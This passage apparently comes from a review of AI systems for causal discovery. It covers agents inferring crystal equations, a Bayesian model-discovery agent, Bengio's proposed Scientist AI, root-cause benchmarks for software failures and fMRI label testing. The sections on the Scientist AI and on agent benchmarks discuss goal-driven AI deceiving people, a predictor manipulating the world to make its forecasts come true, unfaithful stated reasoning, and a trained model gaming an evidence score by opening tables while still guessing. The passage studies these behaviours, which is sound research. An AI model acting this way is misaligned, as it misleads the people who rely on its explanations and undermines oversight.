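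The opposite variant, in which the agent could intervene but had no records, gave a more worrying result. With four variables and three interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly every time. Yet only 31% of the arrows it named were real, and it did about as badly on the arrows that lead directly to the frequency. Wrong equations seem unlikely to give the right frequency so reliably, so the agent probably calculated its answers in some way that it did not record in its written hypotheses. If so, those hypotheses, besides being wrong about the crystals, were unfaithful explanations of the agent's predictions.

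GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on three variables, but its experiments did not always single out the answer it gave. Yang and colleagues counted how many causal models remained possible after each agent's interventions, and the average for GPT-5.2 was 1.48. In the episodes where more than one model remained, it may have guessed well or used numerical clues that the count leaves out.

GPT-5-mini failed for more ordinary reasons. It typically stopped with about half of its interventions unused, and when it failed, its final hypothesis often contradicted data it had already collected. Adding one step to check the hypothesis against those data raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. That is only six more episodes solved out of 50, each run once, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

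Better data did not solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini well-chosen interventions instead of letting it pick its own, its accuracy on four variables rose to 90%, but its F1 score for the arrows fell from 0.79 to 0.73. The model used the extra data to fit the frequency equation but recovered no more of the rest of the graph.

The instructions may also have limited the models' performance. They require the agent to derive its equation by causal reasoning and forbid it to fit a curve to the data, though a scientist would normally do both.

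### Keeping several mechanisms in play

An agent that settles on one graph early has no record of how plausible the alternatives were. In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a program instead keeps a pool of possible mechanisms, each with a weight that works roughly like a probability. The language model only proposes mechanisms. Ordinary numerical code fits them to the data, sets their weights, chooses the experiments and makes the forecasts.

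One of Murphy's benchmarks concerns the speed of enzyme reactions, which can depend on seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of various substances. The agent starts with three measurements and a pool of nine textbook rate laws, plus up to 12 that the language model suggests. The program fits the constants in each law and then calculates a score called the Bayesian information criterion:

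BIC = N ln(RSS/N) + C ln N

Here N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of the squared errors after scaling for noise, and C is the number of constants in the law. A lower BIC is better, and each law's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2). The second term penalises complicated laws. After 15 measurements, for example, an extra constant cuts a law's weight to about a quarter (1/√15) unless it improves the fit.

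The program then looks for the experiment for which the laws' predictions differ most, as measured by their weighted variance. In the crystal example, suppose both graphs have a weight of 50%. If the agent sets the temperature to 40, the graphs predict frequencies of 250 and 160. Each is 45 away from the average of 205, so the variance is 45² = 2,025. Measuring the manipulator crystal again without touching it would score zero, because both graphs predict 160. EvoSCM, the method that did well on DiscoverPhysics, chooses experiments in a similar way.

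After each experiment, the program refits the laws and updates their weights. If the best law still fits badly, the program shows the language model where the current laws go wrong and requests six more laws, because reweighting can't produce a law that is missing from the pool. After 15 measurements, the version with language model proposals had a pass rate 33 percentage points higher than a version limited to the nine textbook laws. In a test on 12 reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement reduced the average squared forecasting error by 69% compared with choosing them at random.

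To pass, a law must accurately predict reaction speeds under conditions the agent has not tried. With 25 measurements, Murphy's agent passed 78.4% of 171 runs covering 57 simulated reactions. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that pairs a language model with an automated search for equations, passed 15.8%. Nine of the 57 reactions follow textbook laws that Murphy's agent starts with, but these nine account for only a small part of the gap.

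Murphy deliberately scores an agent's forecasts, not whether it found the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can predict the same results for every intervention of interest. That is reasonable for someone who only needs forecasts, but it allows false causal claims to pass. In one reaction, the agent found the true law but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors, for acidity and the concentrations of two substances. Its forecasts were accurate enough to pass, even though the agent's version of the law implies that these three irrelevant inputs affect the reaction. CausaLab would have penalized them as false arrows.

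The weights always add up to 100% over the laws in the pool, even if the true law is not among them, and Murphy does not present them as calibrated probabilities that a mechanism is true. In the chemistry tests, the agent forecasts from its top-weighted law alone, so we can learn little from its success there about whether averaging over several mechanisms helps. It does average in another benchmark, which simulates 30 people with diabetes. For each person, the agent observes two six-hour episodes, chooses four more, and then forecasts how that person's blood sugar will respond to new schedules of meals and insulin.

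### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a general AI system, the Scientist AI, that would also weigh several explanations. They worry about AI agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people to achieve them, so the Scientist AI would have no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. They want scientists to use it for research and developers to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm.

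The system would answer a question with a probability. It could also list the statements it relied on, and a reader could ask it to justify each one. For example, if asked whether a new drug would lower blood pressure, it might answer 70% and list the claim that the drug relaxes artery walls, with a probability for that claim.

To address the causal-parrot problem, the design includes a step before training called contextualisation, which would turn a sentence such as "this drug works" into a record that a particular source said so. The drug's effectiveness would then be one possible explanation for why the source said it.

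Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and its manufacturer would praise it 90% of the time if it worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. If the manufacturer praises it, the probability that it works is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. A system that merely imitated the manufacturer would call the drug effective without mentioning the 40% chance that it doesn't work.

Most of what has followed is theory. In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical safety case. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out what contextualisation must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero's listed research also includes a non-technical overview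 of the design and a study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own activations.

The safety case limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor to at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. If the first were one in a million and the second were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that the second is small because nothing in the training rewards such answers. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem is reassuring only if the product is small, and nobody can measure either number for a full Scientist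 AI until someone builds one.

### Objections and replies

A predictive system might learn to influence the world so that its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and that the consequences of its answers would never affect which version of it training selects. This training setup removes one clear incentive to manipulate people. The system could still predict the effects of publishing a forecast by treating publication as an intervention in Pearl's sense. The safety case explicitly excludes agents that developers build on top of the predictor and people who misuse it.

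Another objection is that nearly all text outside mathematics and formal science consists of people's claims, so the system would rarely see a plain fact during training. It might then be bad at judging what is true, as opposed to what people say. The reply is that the system must always consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of a claim, and that a single fact can explain why many independent sources agree. That seems right when the sources are independent. But sources also agree when they repeat a popular myth, and the system would have to work out that they copied one another. Bengio and colleagues treat the success of this approach as an assumption that needs testing.

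Critics can also ask whether the system's stated reasons would be its real ones. A model's answers may not reflect what it represents internally, a general problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. CausaLab's results suggest how this could look in practice, since they include correct predictions alongside hypotheses that could not have produced them. The Scientist AI would use the probabilities of its stated reasons to calculate its final answer. Reasons that did not support the conclusion would create inconsistencies, which the training penalises.

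This ties the explanation to the answer more closely than in an ordinary language model, but the link has two gaps. The system can also answer directly from its neural network, without listing any reasons. And the network may contain information that it cannot express in words, which is why Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem.

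## Tracing a software failure to its cause

When a website slows down, its engineers want a singular causal claim, which is a claim about what went wrong in that system at that time. They increasingly use language models to look for one. Such a claim is narrower than a force law, which applies to every particle of its kind, or CausaLab's equations, which apply to every crystal in an episode.

A large website often consists of many small programs, called services, that send one another requests. Engineers monitor these services through logs, metrics and traces. Logs are messages that a service writes as it runs. Metrics are regular measurements, such as how busy a processor is. A trace records the path of one request through the services and how long each stage took. Root cause analysis means working back from these records to the original fault.

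Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, point out that symptoms can appear far from their causes. A service that waits for a slow service becomes slow itself, and so does anything waiting for it. According to *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a small delay can even make the calling service's response times look more abnormal than those of the service at fault. The faulty service tends to be abnormal internally as well, for example in its memory use.

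### The first OpenRCA benchmark

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 335 failures from three companies' systems, with 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. The agent had to identify which component failed, when and why. When the benchmark came out in January 2025, the top entry on its leaderboard (Microsoft, *OpenRCA*, 2025) got 11.34% of cases fully right.

The benchmark had no labels for how each fault led to its symptom, so an agent that correctly guessed the component, reason and time scored the same as one that had traced the failure step by step.

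### Working forward from a known fault

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides those missing labels for 500 failures. Engineers break part of a working system on purpose, so they know the cause before the symptoms appear. A labelling protocol called PAVE then traces the fault forward through its effects and labels each step to the symptom. In one case from a published selection, *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, someone overloaded the processor of a hotel site's search service, which set off alarms there and at the frontend, the service that customers use directly.

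In a hypothetical system, a frontend calls a search service, which calls a price service, which reads from a database. Engineers overload the database's processor and compare response times before and after.

| Service | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 5 ms | 400 ms |
| Prices | 20 ms | 415 ms |
| Search | 60 ms | 455 ms |
| Frontend | 150 ms | 545 ms |
| Recommendations (loads separately) | 700 ms | 700 ms |

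The database slows by 395 ms, and every service that waits for it slows by the same amount. The slowdown therefore spreads from the database to prices, search and the frontend. Someone working backwards from the slow frontend would have more possible causes to check at each step, including the recommendations service, which is the slowest but was just as slow before the fault.

Overloading the database is an intervention, so it gives good evidence that the database caused the slowdown, but it does not by itself prove the links in between. If the search service also read from the database directly, it would slow down whether or not it was waiting for prices. Engineers can use traces to see which service was waiting for which, and they could test the link by giving the price service a stored copy of the prices and seeing whether search recovers.

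Fang and colleagues tested 11 models. On average, agents named at least one service that was at fault in 76.0% of cases, and connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. So in 14.5% of cases, or about a fifth of those with a correct service, the agent named the service but did not give a verified path from it to the symptom.

Agents named the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases. In another 55.3%, they named a correct service but missed another cause or included something that wasn't a cause. An agent that lists several candidates is more likely to include a correct one, so the 76.0% of cases with at least one correct service is a generous measure of how well these agents diagnose failures.

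### Right culprit, wrong path

An agent can identify the right cause by luck or by a shortcut. In the made-up chain of four services, it might see that the database is busy and blame it because databases often cause slowdowns, without checking whether anything was waiting for it. Some benchmarks reward such guesses. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that in most cases in existing benchmarks, the faulty service also shows the strongest symptom, so an agent could do well just by picking the service with the strongest symptom.

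The path matters because it affects what the engineers do next. Suppose the agent correctly traces the slow frontend to the database but wrongly identifies delayed logins as the link between them. The engineers might add login servers, which wouldn't help. If they knew that searches were waiting for prices, they could show customers stored prices while someone repaired the database. They could also check each link in the traces before doing anything drastic, such as restarting a database that other services need.

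During a live incident, there is no known correct answer to check a diagnosis against. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing failures in large-scale infrastructure, contrasts this with coding, where an agent can usually run a repeatable test. An agent can also reach the right diagnosis by luck after an unreliable investigation, so it may get the next one wrong.

How often an AI agent names the right cause without enough evidence depends on how much evidence the test requires. Wang, Yu and Huang (2026) found that GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another. These rates are about twice the share in OpenRCA 2.0, but the two tests have different standards. An agent with incomplete evidence may also have had good reason for its answer.

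### Following 5,000 investigations

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined how agents reach their diagnoses. They ran ten combinations of agent software and language model on each of 500 injected failures in a train-booking system. They also reconstructed how each fault spread, using the records and the known connections between services, and two reviewers checked every path.

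At the end of a run, the agent names a culprit and draws its own graph of how the fault spread. Lu and colleagues calculate one F1 score for the services in the graph and another for the directed links between them. A perfect graph scores 1 on both. CausaLab also used F1 to score its arrows. The scores below cover only the runs in which the agent named a correct culprit.

| Agent software | Model | Correct culprit | Services (F1) | Links (F1) |
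|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen3.5 | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| OpenRCA's agent | Qwen3.5 | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5 | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen3.5 | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Even successful agents were clearly worse at identifying the causal links between services than the affected services themselves. An agent can spot an affected service from its unusual measurements, but to identify a link it has to work out which service disturbed which.

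Lu and colleagues emphasise that Sonnet identified the correct culprit in many more cases than Qwen but produced hardly better graphs. This comparison probably understates Sonnet's advantage, because its average includes more cases and the extra ones are likely to be hard. Over all 500 cases, whether or not the culprit was correct, the score for links rose from 0.59 with Qwen to 0.64 with Sonnet.

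ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy also held up better on long chains with Sonnet than with Qwen. With Qwen, it fell from 85.5% when the symptom was two steps from the fault to 57.1% when it was five steps away. With Sonnet, it fell from 88.2% to 85.7%. The five-step figures appear to be based on 21 cases, of which ThinkDepth.ai solved 12 with Qwen and 18 with Sonnet.

An agent could draw a correct graph without checking it, because the agents drew their graphs at the end and did not have to test the links they included. ThinkDepth.ai claimed a link it had not tested in 54% of the Sonnet runs where it named the wrong culprit, and in 68% of such Qwen runs.

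Some failed investigations came close to the cause. In one, the agent reached the faulty service around step 37 but never looked at its metrics, and went back to blame the service that showed the symptom. Other agents took missing data as a sign that a service was healthy, although a crashed service may report nothing. Qwen's typical mistake was failing to look for the decisive evidence. Sonnet more often found the evidence but misread it, for example by mistaking which of two services was affecting the other.

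Longer investigations were not necessarily more successful. ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen averaged 51 rounds of queries when it failed and 43 when it succeeded, perhaps because harder cases take longer. On *ITBench-AA*, another benchmark for diagnosing incidents, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while the open-weight Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%.

Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools, to address the common mistakes. It summarises the available data before the agent's first query, reminds the agent of checks that agents often skip, and makes the agent compare its draft answer with the evidence. In one case, an agent had wrongly attributed a failure to an advertising service that was always noisy. With DiagGuard, it found the real cause, a fault in a storage machine's disk.

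DiagGuard raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 tested combinations of benchmark, software and model. On one benchmark, it also cut the share of runs with an untested link from 57.3% to 44.7%. It did not reduce misinterpretations of the measurements. Reminders seem to get agents to collect more evidence without making them much better at interpreting it.

### Scoring the evidence and training on the score

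*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) grades an agent on which evidence it looked at before answering. Its benchmark covers data pipelines, in which programs combine and transform tables to produce figures such as a company's daily revenue. These pipelines can go wrong without an error message.

In the main example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. A mistake in a date filter put the previous day's exchange rates into the rates table. The wrong rates affect the payments table, then the revenue table, then the dashboard. The three tables form the evidence path. The example also includes a false lead, a report that attributes the error to the dashboard's own query.

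Two agents correctly name the rates table as the cause. One covers the whole path by inspecting the rates and payments and tracing the connections, while the other covers only a third of it. DataTrace marks a correct answer as a lucky guess if the agent covered less than half the path, so it credits only the first agent with a supported diagnosis.

Seven leading models found the right cause 48% of the time on average, and about 18% of each model's correct answers lacked support. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 68.8% of its answers correct and 58.6% both correct and supported.

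All 75 unsupported correct answers came from failures that produced an explicit error. The 105 correct diagnoses of silent failures all had enough support. An error message can reveal the cause, for example by naming a column that someone has renamed. In a pilot test on such cases, GPT-5 was right every time, but 92% of its answers counted as lucky guesses. "Lucky" seems harsh, since the error message is itself evidence, but the message does not show how the renamed column led to the error, as the missing evidence would have.

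The score can also be unfair to an agent that takes another valid route, because DataTrace accepts only one path per task. In 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route from cause to symptom could fall below the threshold.

Kwok and colleagues then used the evidence score to train an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B. The model attempted each task several times, and the training favoured attempts that reached the right answer after inspecting more of the evidence path. On about 500 new tasks, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Training it instead to imitate model investigations reduced its accuracy to 17.1% and left more than half of its correct answers unsupported.

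These gains may not carry over to other settings. Kwok and colleagues trained a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a related method and tested it on the main benchmark. The share of its correct answers that were unsupported fell only from 13.3% to 13.0%.

The score also has a weakness as a training target because it records whether an agent opened a table, not whether the agent used it to reach the answer. A model could learn to open the expected tables and still guess. Researchers could test for this by changing a table's contents and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Kwok and colleagues have done only a small pilot of this kind, in which they hid evidence from the agent.

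### Whether the records contain the answer

A low score is unfair if the records do not single out a cause. The software vendor Traversal raises this objection to the first OpenRCA in a blog post, *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*. Engineers would normally also check what their colleagues had recently released or reconfigured, and logs, metrics and traces may not show these changes.

In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) looked for the missing evidence in 70 OpenRCA cases. In 69 of them, the component listed as the cause in the benchmark had at least one abnormal metric. But the model that searched for a chain of evidence already had the answer, as did the two engineers who checked a sample of its work. A search that starts from the answer can usually find something that seems to support it, and many components that didn't cause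 the failure may have looked just as abnormal.

Gopal and Krishnan's other experiment is better evidence against the objection. They gave GPT-5.2 the same precomputed evidence with and without a document of diagnostic rules, which another program had extracted from failures on a separate copy of the system. The rules raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 28 out of 78, so in many of the failures the model had the evidence it needed but did not know how to read it. When they also removed a prescribed five-step procedure, the number rose to 33. This experiment cannot show whether the remaining 45 cases are unsolvable or merely hard. Giving the records to experienced engineers who have not seen the answers would help.

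### Injected faults and real ones

One step in that procedure told the model to favour the component that became abnormal first, a sensible rule since causes come before effects. Deleting only this instruction raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 19 and cut the typical error in the estimated start time from 700 seconds to 34. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the records often begin while the system is still recovering from the previous injected fault, in which case the earliest abnormality belongs to a different failure. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, a sound diagnostic rule lowered the score because of how the benchmark's records were made.

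Injected faults also differ in kind from natural ones. Those in *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite* include overloaded processors, lost network traffic, killed programs and corrupted databases. Real failures may begin with a bad software release, or need two conditions at once, such as a small bug and heavy load. The systems that Lu and colleagues used are also open source, so their code may have been in a model's training data, which could not be true of a company's private code.

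DataTrace includes some real failures from the public histories of software projects. It keeps a failure only if the symptom can be reproduced in the old version and disappears in the repaired one. The repair acts as the intervention, so nobody has to inject a fault. In a small comparison, three models ranked in the same order on real failures as on injected ones, although the mix of faults differed. The main scores still come from injected faults. A repair can also remove a symptom without removing its cause, as when engineers restart a program that is slowly running out of memory.

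## Explaining what brain regions respond to, and testing it in a scanner

Neuroscientists can rarely interfere directly with a healthy person's brain, but they can choose what the person reads or hears and measure how each part of the brain responds. They often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres wide, called voxels.

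Language models have become the most accurate tools for predicting how voxels respond to language. But the predictions come from thousands of numerical weights, and people can't tell from these what a voxel responds to. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, turned such predictions into short labels like "food preparation". They had a language model write new stories from the labels, and scanned people as they read the stories. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*.

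### From 20 hours of stories to a label

Three people each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories in the scanner. Antonello and colleagues ran the transcripts through two open-weight language models, LLaMA and OPT, which produced an activation for each word. For each voxel, they fitted a formula that predicts the response from the activations of the preceding few seconds. Leaving out the time delays, it looks like this:

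predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the numbers in the activation and the w's are the voxel's own weights. Neuroscientists call this an encoding model. Antonello and colleagues tested it on stories they had not used to fit it, and kept only voxels where the correlation between predicted and actual responses was above 0.15. The correlation was above 0.7 for some voxels.

To label a voxel, a program runs a large catalogue of one- to three-word phrases through the voxel's encoding model. It takes the 50 phrases with the highest predicted response and asks GPT-4 for the common theme of a random 30. GPT-4 suggests five labels, then writes new phrases to fit each one. The program keeps the label whose new phrases get the highest predicted response.

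Antonello and colleagues labelled 500 voxels per person this way and chose 17 for the new experiment. They ranked the voxels by stability, meaning how closely the LLaMA and OPT versions of the encoding model matched in their predictions of which phrases would produce a response. They then picked the 17 by hand from the 40 most stable, to get varied labels. The results therefore describe some of the most promising voxels, and results for a typical voxel would probably be worse.

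### Back in the scanner

GPT-4 wrote each new story one paragraph at a time, with instructions to keep the plot coherent while moving on to the next label. Participant S02 read six of these stories, and the other two participants, S01 and S03, read two each. The words appeared on a screen at about the speed of speech. In a later check, S02 listened to five of the stories in a synthetic voice, and this worked slightly less well than reading.

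The score for a voxel is its average response during its own paragraphs minus its average response during all the others. The score was positive for 41 of the 51 voxels, compared with about 25 expected if the labels were useless. The average score was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's normal variation. The rise was statistically significant in each person, with p-values of 0.020 for S01, less than 0.00001 for S02 and 0.009 for S03.

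These are some of the 17 results for S02:

| Label | Rise in response (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 0.60 |
| Locations | 0.46 |
| Birthdays | 0.26 |
| Death | 0.06 |
| Hair and clothing | −0.10 |
| Surprise | −0.14 |

An average rise of 0.198 is small. If responses follow a bell curve, a single measurement during a matching paragraph would be higher than one during another paragraph only about 56% of the time. The rise is small partly because fMRI is noisy. Antonello and colleagues estimate that even a perfect result would have been between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. That estimate is rough, since four of S02's voxels exceeded the lowest estimate of their own maximum. S01 also moved more than the others, which blurs the measurements.

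Three participants are enough to show that the effect exists, because each person's data amount to a separate experiment, but too few to show how often such labels would be confirmed across the population.

### Why this tests the label

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues had already used an encoding model to control brain responses, but without a verbal explanation. They ranked about 1.8 million sentences by the response the model predicted in the brain's language regions, and showed the top and bottom 250 to three new people. Compared with ordinary sentences, the top ones, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", raised the response by 86%, and the bottom ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch", lowered it by 98%. The method worked well without anyone needing to know what the top sentences had in common.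 Tuckute and colleagues later found that surprising and badly formed sentences tend to produce stronger responses.

Other work describes what brain regions respond to without testing the descriptions in a new experiment. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) finds the images that most strongly elicit a pattern of brain activity and describes what they have in common. Such a description can fit those images and still be wrong about new ones.

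In generative causal testing, the new stories are based on the label, so a bad label can fail even when the encoding model is right. Suppose a voxel's top phrases were "two cups of flour", "half a pound of butter" and "three large eggs". GPT-4 might label the voxel "food preparation" when it responds to quantities. The encoding model would still predict the voxel's response to all three phrases correctly. But the label would fail the test, because a new paragraph about someone frying onions, with no quantities, would produce little response.

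The test does not fully separate the label from the encoding model, because the instructions to GPT-4 also included some of the voxel's top phrases. When these phrases appeared on the screen, the response rose and peaked about six seconds later, as fMRI responses normally do. Some of the effect may therefore come from these phrases, which the encoding model had picked, rather than from the label. Antonello and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at other voxels that had received the same label. These also responded to the paragraphs, with an average rise of 0.14 compared with 0.19 for the target voxels. The label seems to account for most of the effect, though stories written from the labels alone would be a cleaner test.

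When a voxel fails the test, its label may still summarize the encoding model well. The paragraphs for S02 matched their labels well, and the quality of the match had almost no correlation with success. The encoding models also mostly predicted a rise where they should have. Antonello and colleagues conclude that most failures happened because the encoding model was wrong about the brain. Voxels with higher stability scores did better, so researchers can use the scores as some warning of these errors before paying for scanner time.

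### Three regions that respond to places

The same method works on whole regions if the program averages the predictions over their voxels. Antonello and colleagues tried it on eight known regions in S02, and all eight responded significantly more to their own paragraphs. Some labels matched what neuroscientists already believed, such as "body parts" for the extrastriate body area. Others are harder to reconcile with earlier work, such as "personal growth and reflection" for the occipital face area, which is named for its response to faces.

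Three of the eight regions respond to places, and the stories for each one also raised the response in the other two. To find differences between them, the researchers looked for phrases that should drive one region and not the others. Suppose "a quiet street" has predicted responses of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 in the three regions, while "Tokyo" has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. "A quiet street" has the higher prediction for the first region, but that prediction is only 0.05 above the average of the other two. For "Tokyo", the difference is 0.4, so it is much better for telling the regions apart.

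The labels in this table are from S02. Four of the six were the same for S03.

| Region | Original label | Label meant to separate it | Separated in S02? | Separated in S03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial cortex | Travel and location names | Location names | Yes | Yes |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and settings | Unappetizing foods | Yes | Yes |
| Occipital place area | Direction and location descriptions | Spatial positioning and directions | No | Yes |

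Microsoft Research says the method separated all three regions, but it did so only in S03. In S02, the paragraphs about spatial positioning raised the response in all three.

The label "unappetizing foods" describes something that sets the region apart from two similar ones. "Scenes and settings" is still a better description of what the region generally responds to, and someone who saw only "unappetizing foods" would get a very misleading idea of it.

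### When no story separates two regions

Antonello and colleagues also use failed searches as evidence that regions are alike. They studied five regions known as the language network, which some neuroscientists believe are functionally indistinguishable. For each region, they looked for stories that would activate it more than the average of the other four. They found none in either of the two people they tested, and consider this strong evidence that the regions are alike.

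They acknowledge that the argument works only if the method would probably have found a difference that existed. Suppose someone initially thinks two regions are equally likely to be alike or different. If the method finds 90% of real differences and never reports a false one, finding no difference raises the probability that the regions are alike to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or 91%. If it finds only 30% of real differences, the probability rises to just 59%.

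Nobody knows the method's true detection rate. It succeeded in five of six attempts on the place regions, which is somewhat encouraging, but the one failure shows that regions can differ even when the search fails. In S02, no story drove the occipital place area more than the other two regions, yet it responded less than the retrosplenial cortex to location names and less than the parahippocampal place area to unappetizing foods. The language network result is stronger than this single failure because the search found nothing for any of the five regions.

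The search is also limited to differences that the encoding models represent and fMRI can detect. Two regions might respond to the same sentences but process them differently, or one might respond a tenth of a second earlier. In either case, the regions would look alike in this experiment.

A second analysis compared how strongly each region responded to each kind of story. The language regions were more alike than 94% of randomly chosen pairs of regions in S02, and more alike than 99% in S03. That is fairly easy to achieve if many of the random regions have little to do with language, so a comparison with other regions that respond to language would be more informative. Tuckute and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that the five regions responded very similarly to one another across 1,000 varied sentences. These regions probably respond to much the same content, but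 this doesn't show that they do the same job.

### New regions in the prefrontal cortex

Antonello and colleagues next searched for unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. S01 could not return to the lab, so they defined candidate regions only in S02 (582) and S03 (535). They kept the regions whose labels were stable, 73 in S02 and 128 in S03. They sorted these labels into four themes and wrote stories for each: dialogue, times, measurements and "recognition", which covers one person noticing another, as in "my friends saw me".

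In S02, 47 of the 73 candidates responded significantly more to their own theme, compared with 21 of 128 in S03. So most stable labels were confirmed in one person but not in the other, although some of the unconfirmed ones might pass with more data.

The counts also overstate the discovery. The candidates averaged 1,019 voxels, each 2.6 mm wide, or about 18 cubic centimetres per candidate. If all 582 were separate, they would fill more than 10 litres, several times the volume of a human brain. The candidates must therefore overlap heavily, and the 47 successes may come from only a handful of distinct areas. The comparison between the two people is better evidence, since areas for the same theme appeared in similar places in both.

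### What else a paragraph contains

A paragraph about food preparation will probably also mention kitchens, hands, heat and family members. The voxel might be responding to any of these. Changing the topic changes many other things too, so the intervention is not surgical in Woodward's sense.

For example, one of S02's voxels was labeled "birthdays", and its response rose by 0.26 during the birthday paragraphs. Antonello and colleagues doubt that anyone has a brain area for birthdays, and suggest that the voxel may respond to social gatherings in general. A story about a wedding or a funeral could help settle this, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

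They did try to separate topics in other ways. The stories for the other two place regions avoided specific place names, so that only the retrosplenial cortex's stories would contain them. In another test, they took two voxels with unrelated labels and wrote paragraphs about the first topic, then both topics together, then the second. Each voxel generally responded when its own topic was present, with or without the other. This makes it less likely that a label works only because of other things that usually appear with its topic, but doesn't rule it out, since a paragraph about food and directions may still mention a kitchen.

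*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) describes *BrainTRACE*, a system that tests for this more directly by editing images. It takes pictures of a concept such as surfing and removes the concept, changing as little else as possible. It also generates pictures of related things, such as a beach or a wave. An encoding model then predicts the brain's response to each picture. About 70% of the regions that an earlier method had identified for 260 concepts failed this test. The supposed surfing region, for instance, probably responds to water, people or body poses.

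That figure may be too pessimistic about the earlier method. The test compares a region's response to the concept with its responses to whichever edited and related pictures excite it most, so a region could respond more strongly to surfing on average and still fail. Most of the evidence also comes from predicted responses, which can differ from the brain's actual responses, as the failed labels in the language experiment show. Even so, the same idea would work well for stories. A researcher could rewrite a cooking scene so that the same people are in the same kitchen but repairing a radio, then scan people as they read both versions.

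A voxel may also respond to several unrelated things. Antonello and colleagues found that predictions from simple models based on a single yes-or-no question about the text correlated with actual responses only about half as well as those from their full encoding models. When they tried to confirm two different labels for the same voxel, usually only one worked. A successful label can therefore be true but leave out much of what the voxel responds to. Labels for the components of artificial networks have the same problem.

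### What drives a region and how it works

Even a complete list of what drives a voxel would not describe a mechanism, because quite different computations could produce the same pattern of responses. The label "food preparation" doesn't explain how the words "chop the onions" lead to a stronger response, or what the brain does with that response.

Elliot Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that a language model's success at predicting brain activity doesn't show that it works the way the brain does. A match between the model's activations and brain activity can help researchers narrow down the possible mechanisms, but it does not identify one. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) provides supporting evidence. Some of a language model's layers predict brain activity better than others. If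 the match came from a shared computation, such as predicting the next word, one would expect measures of that computation to follow the same pattern across layers. Neither of the two measures tested did. The match may instead exist because brains and language models both represent what words mean.

The experiment shows that changing the text changes the region's response, but not that a person needs the region to understand the text. Showing that would take evidence from changes to the brain itself, such as damage. People with damage to the language network have trouble with language, so this evidence exists for the network as a whole. Nobody has comparable evidence for the new prefrontal regions, which might respond to clock times without helping a person understand them.

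## Proposing biological mechanisms for laboratory tests

Biologists usually want to know the mechanism behind a response as well as what causes it, because knowing the mechanism lets them predict the effect of removing or replacing one of its parts.

Several AI systems now propose biological mechanisms. Researchers check these proposals with laboratory experiments, which can take years and may test only part of a proposal. In 2025, Google and a team at Imperial College London avoided the wait by giving an AI system a question that the team had already answered in unpublished work.

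### How a piece of DNA crosses between species

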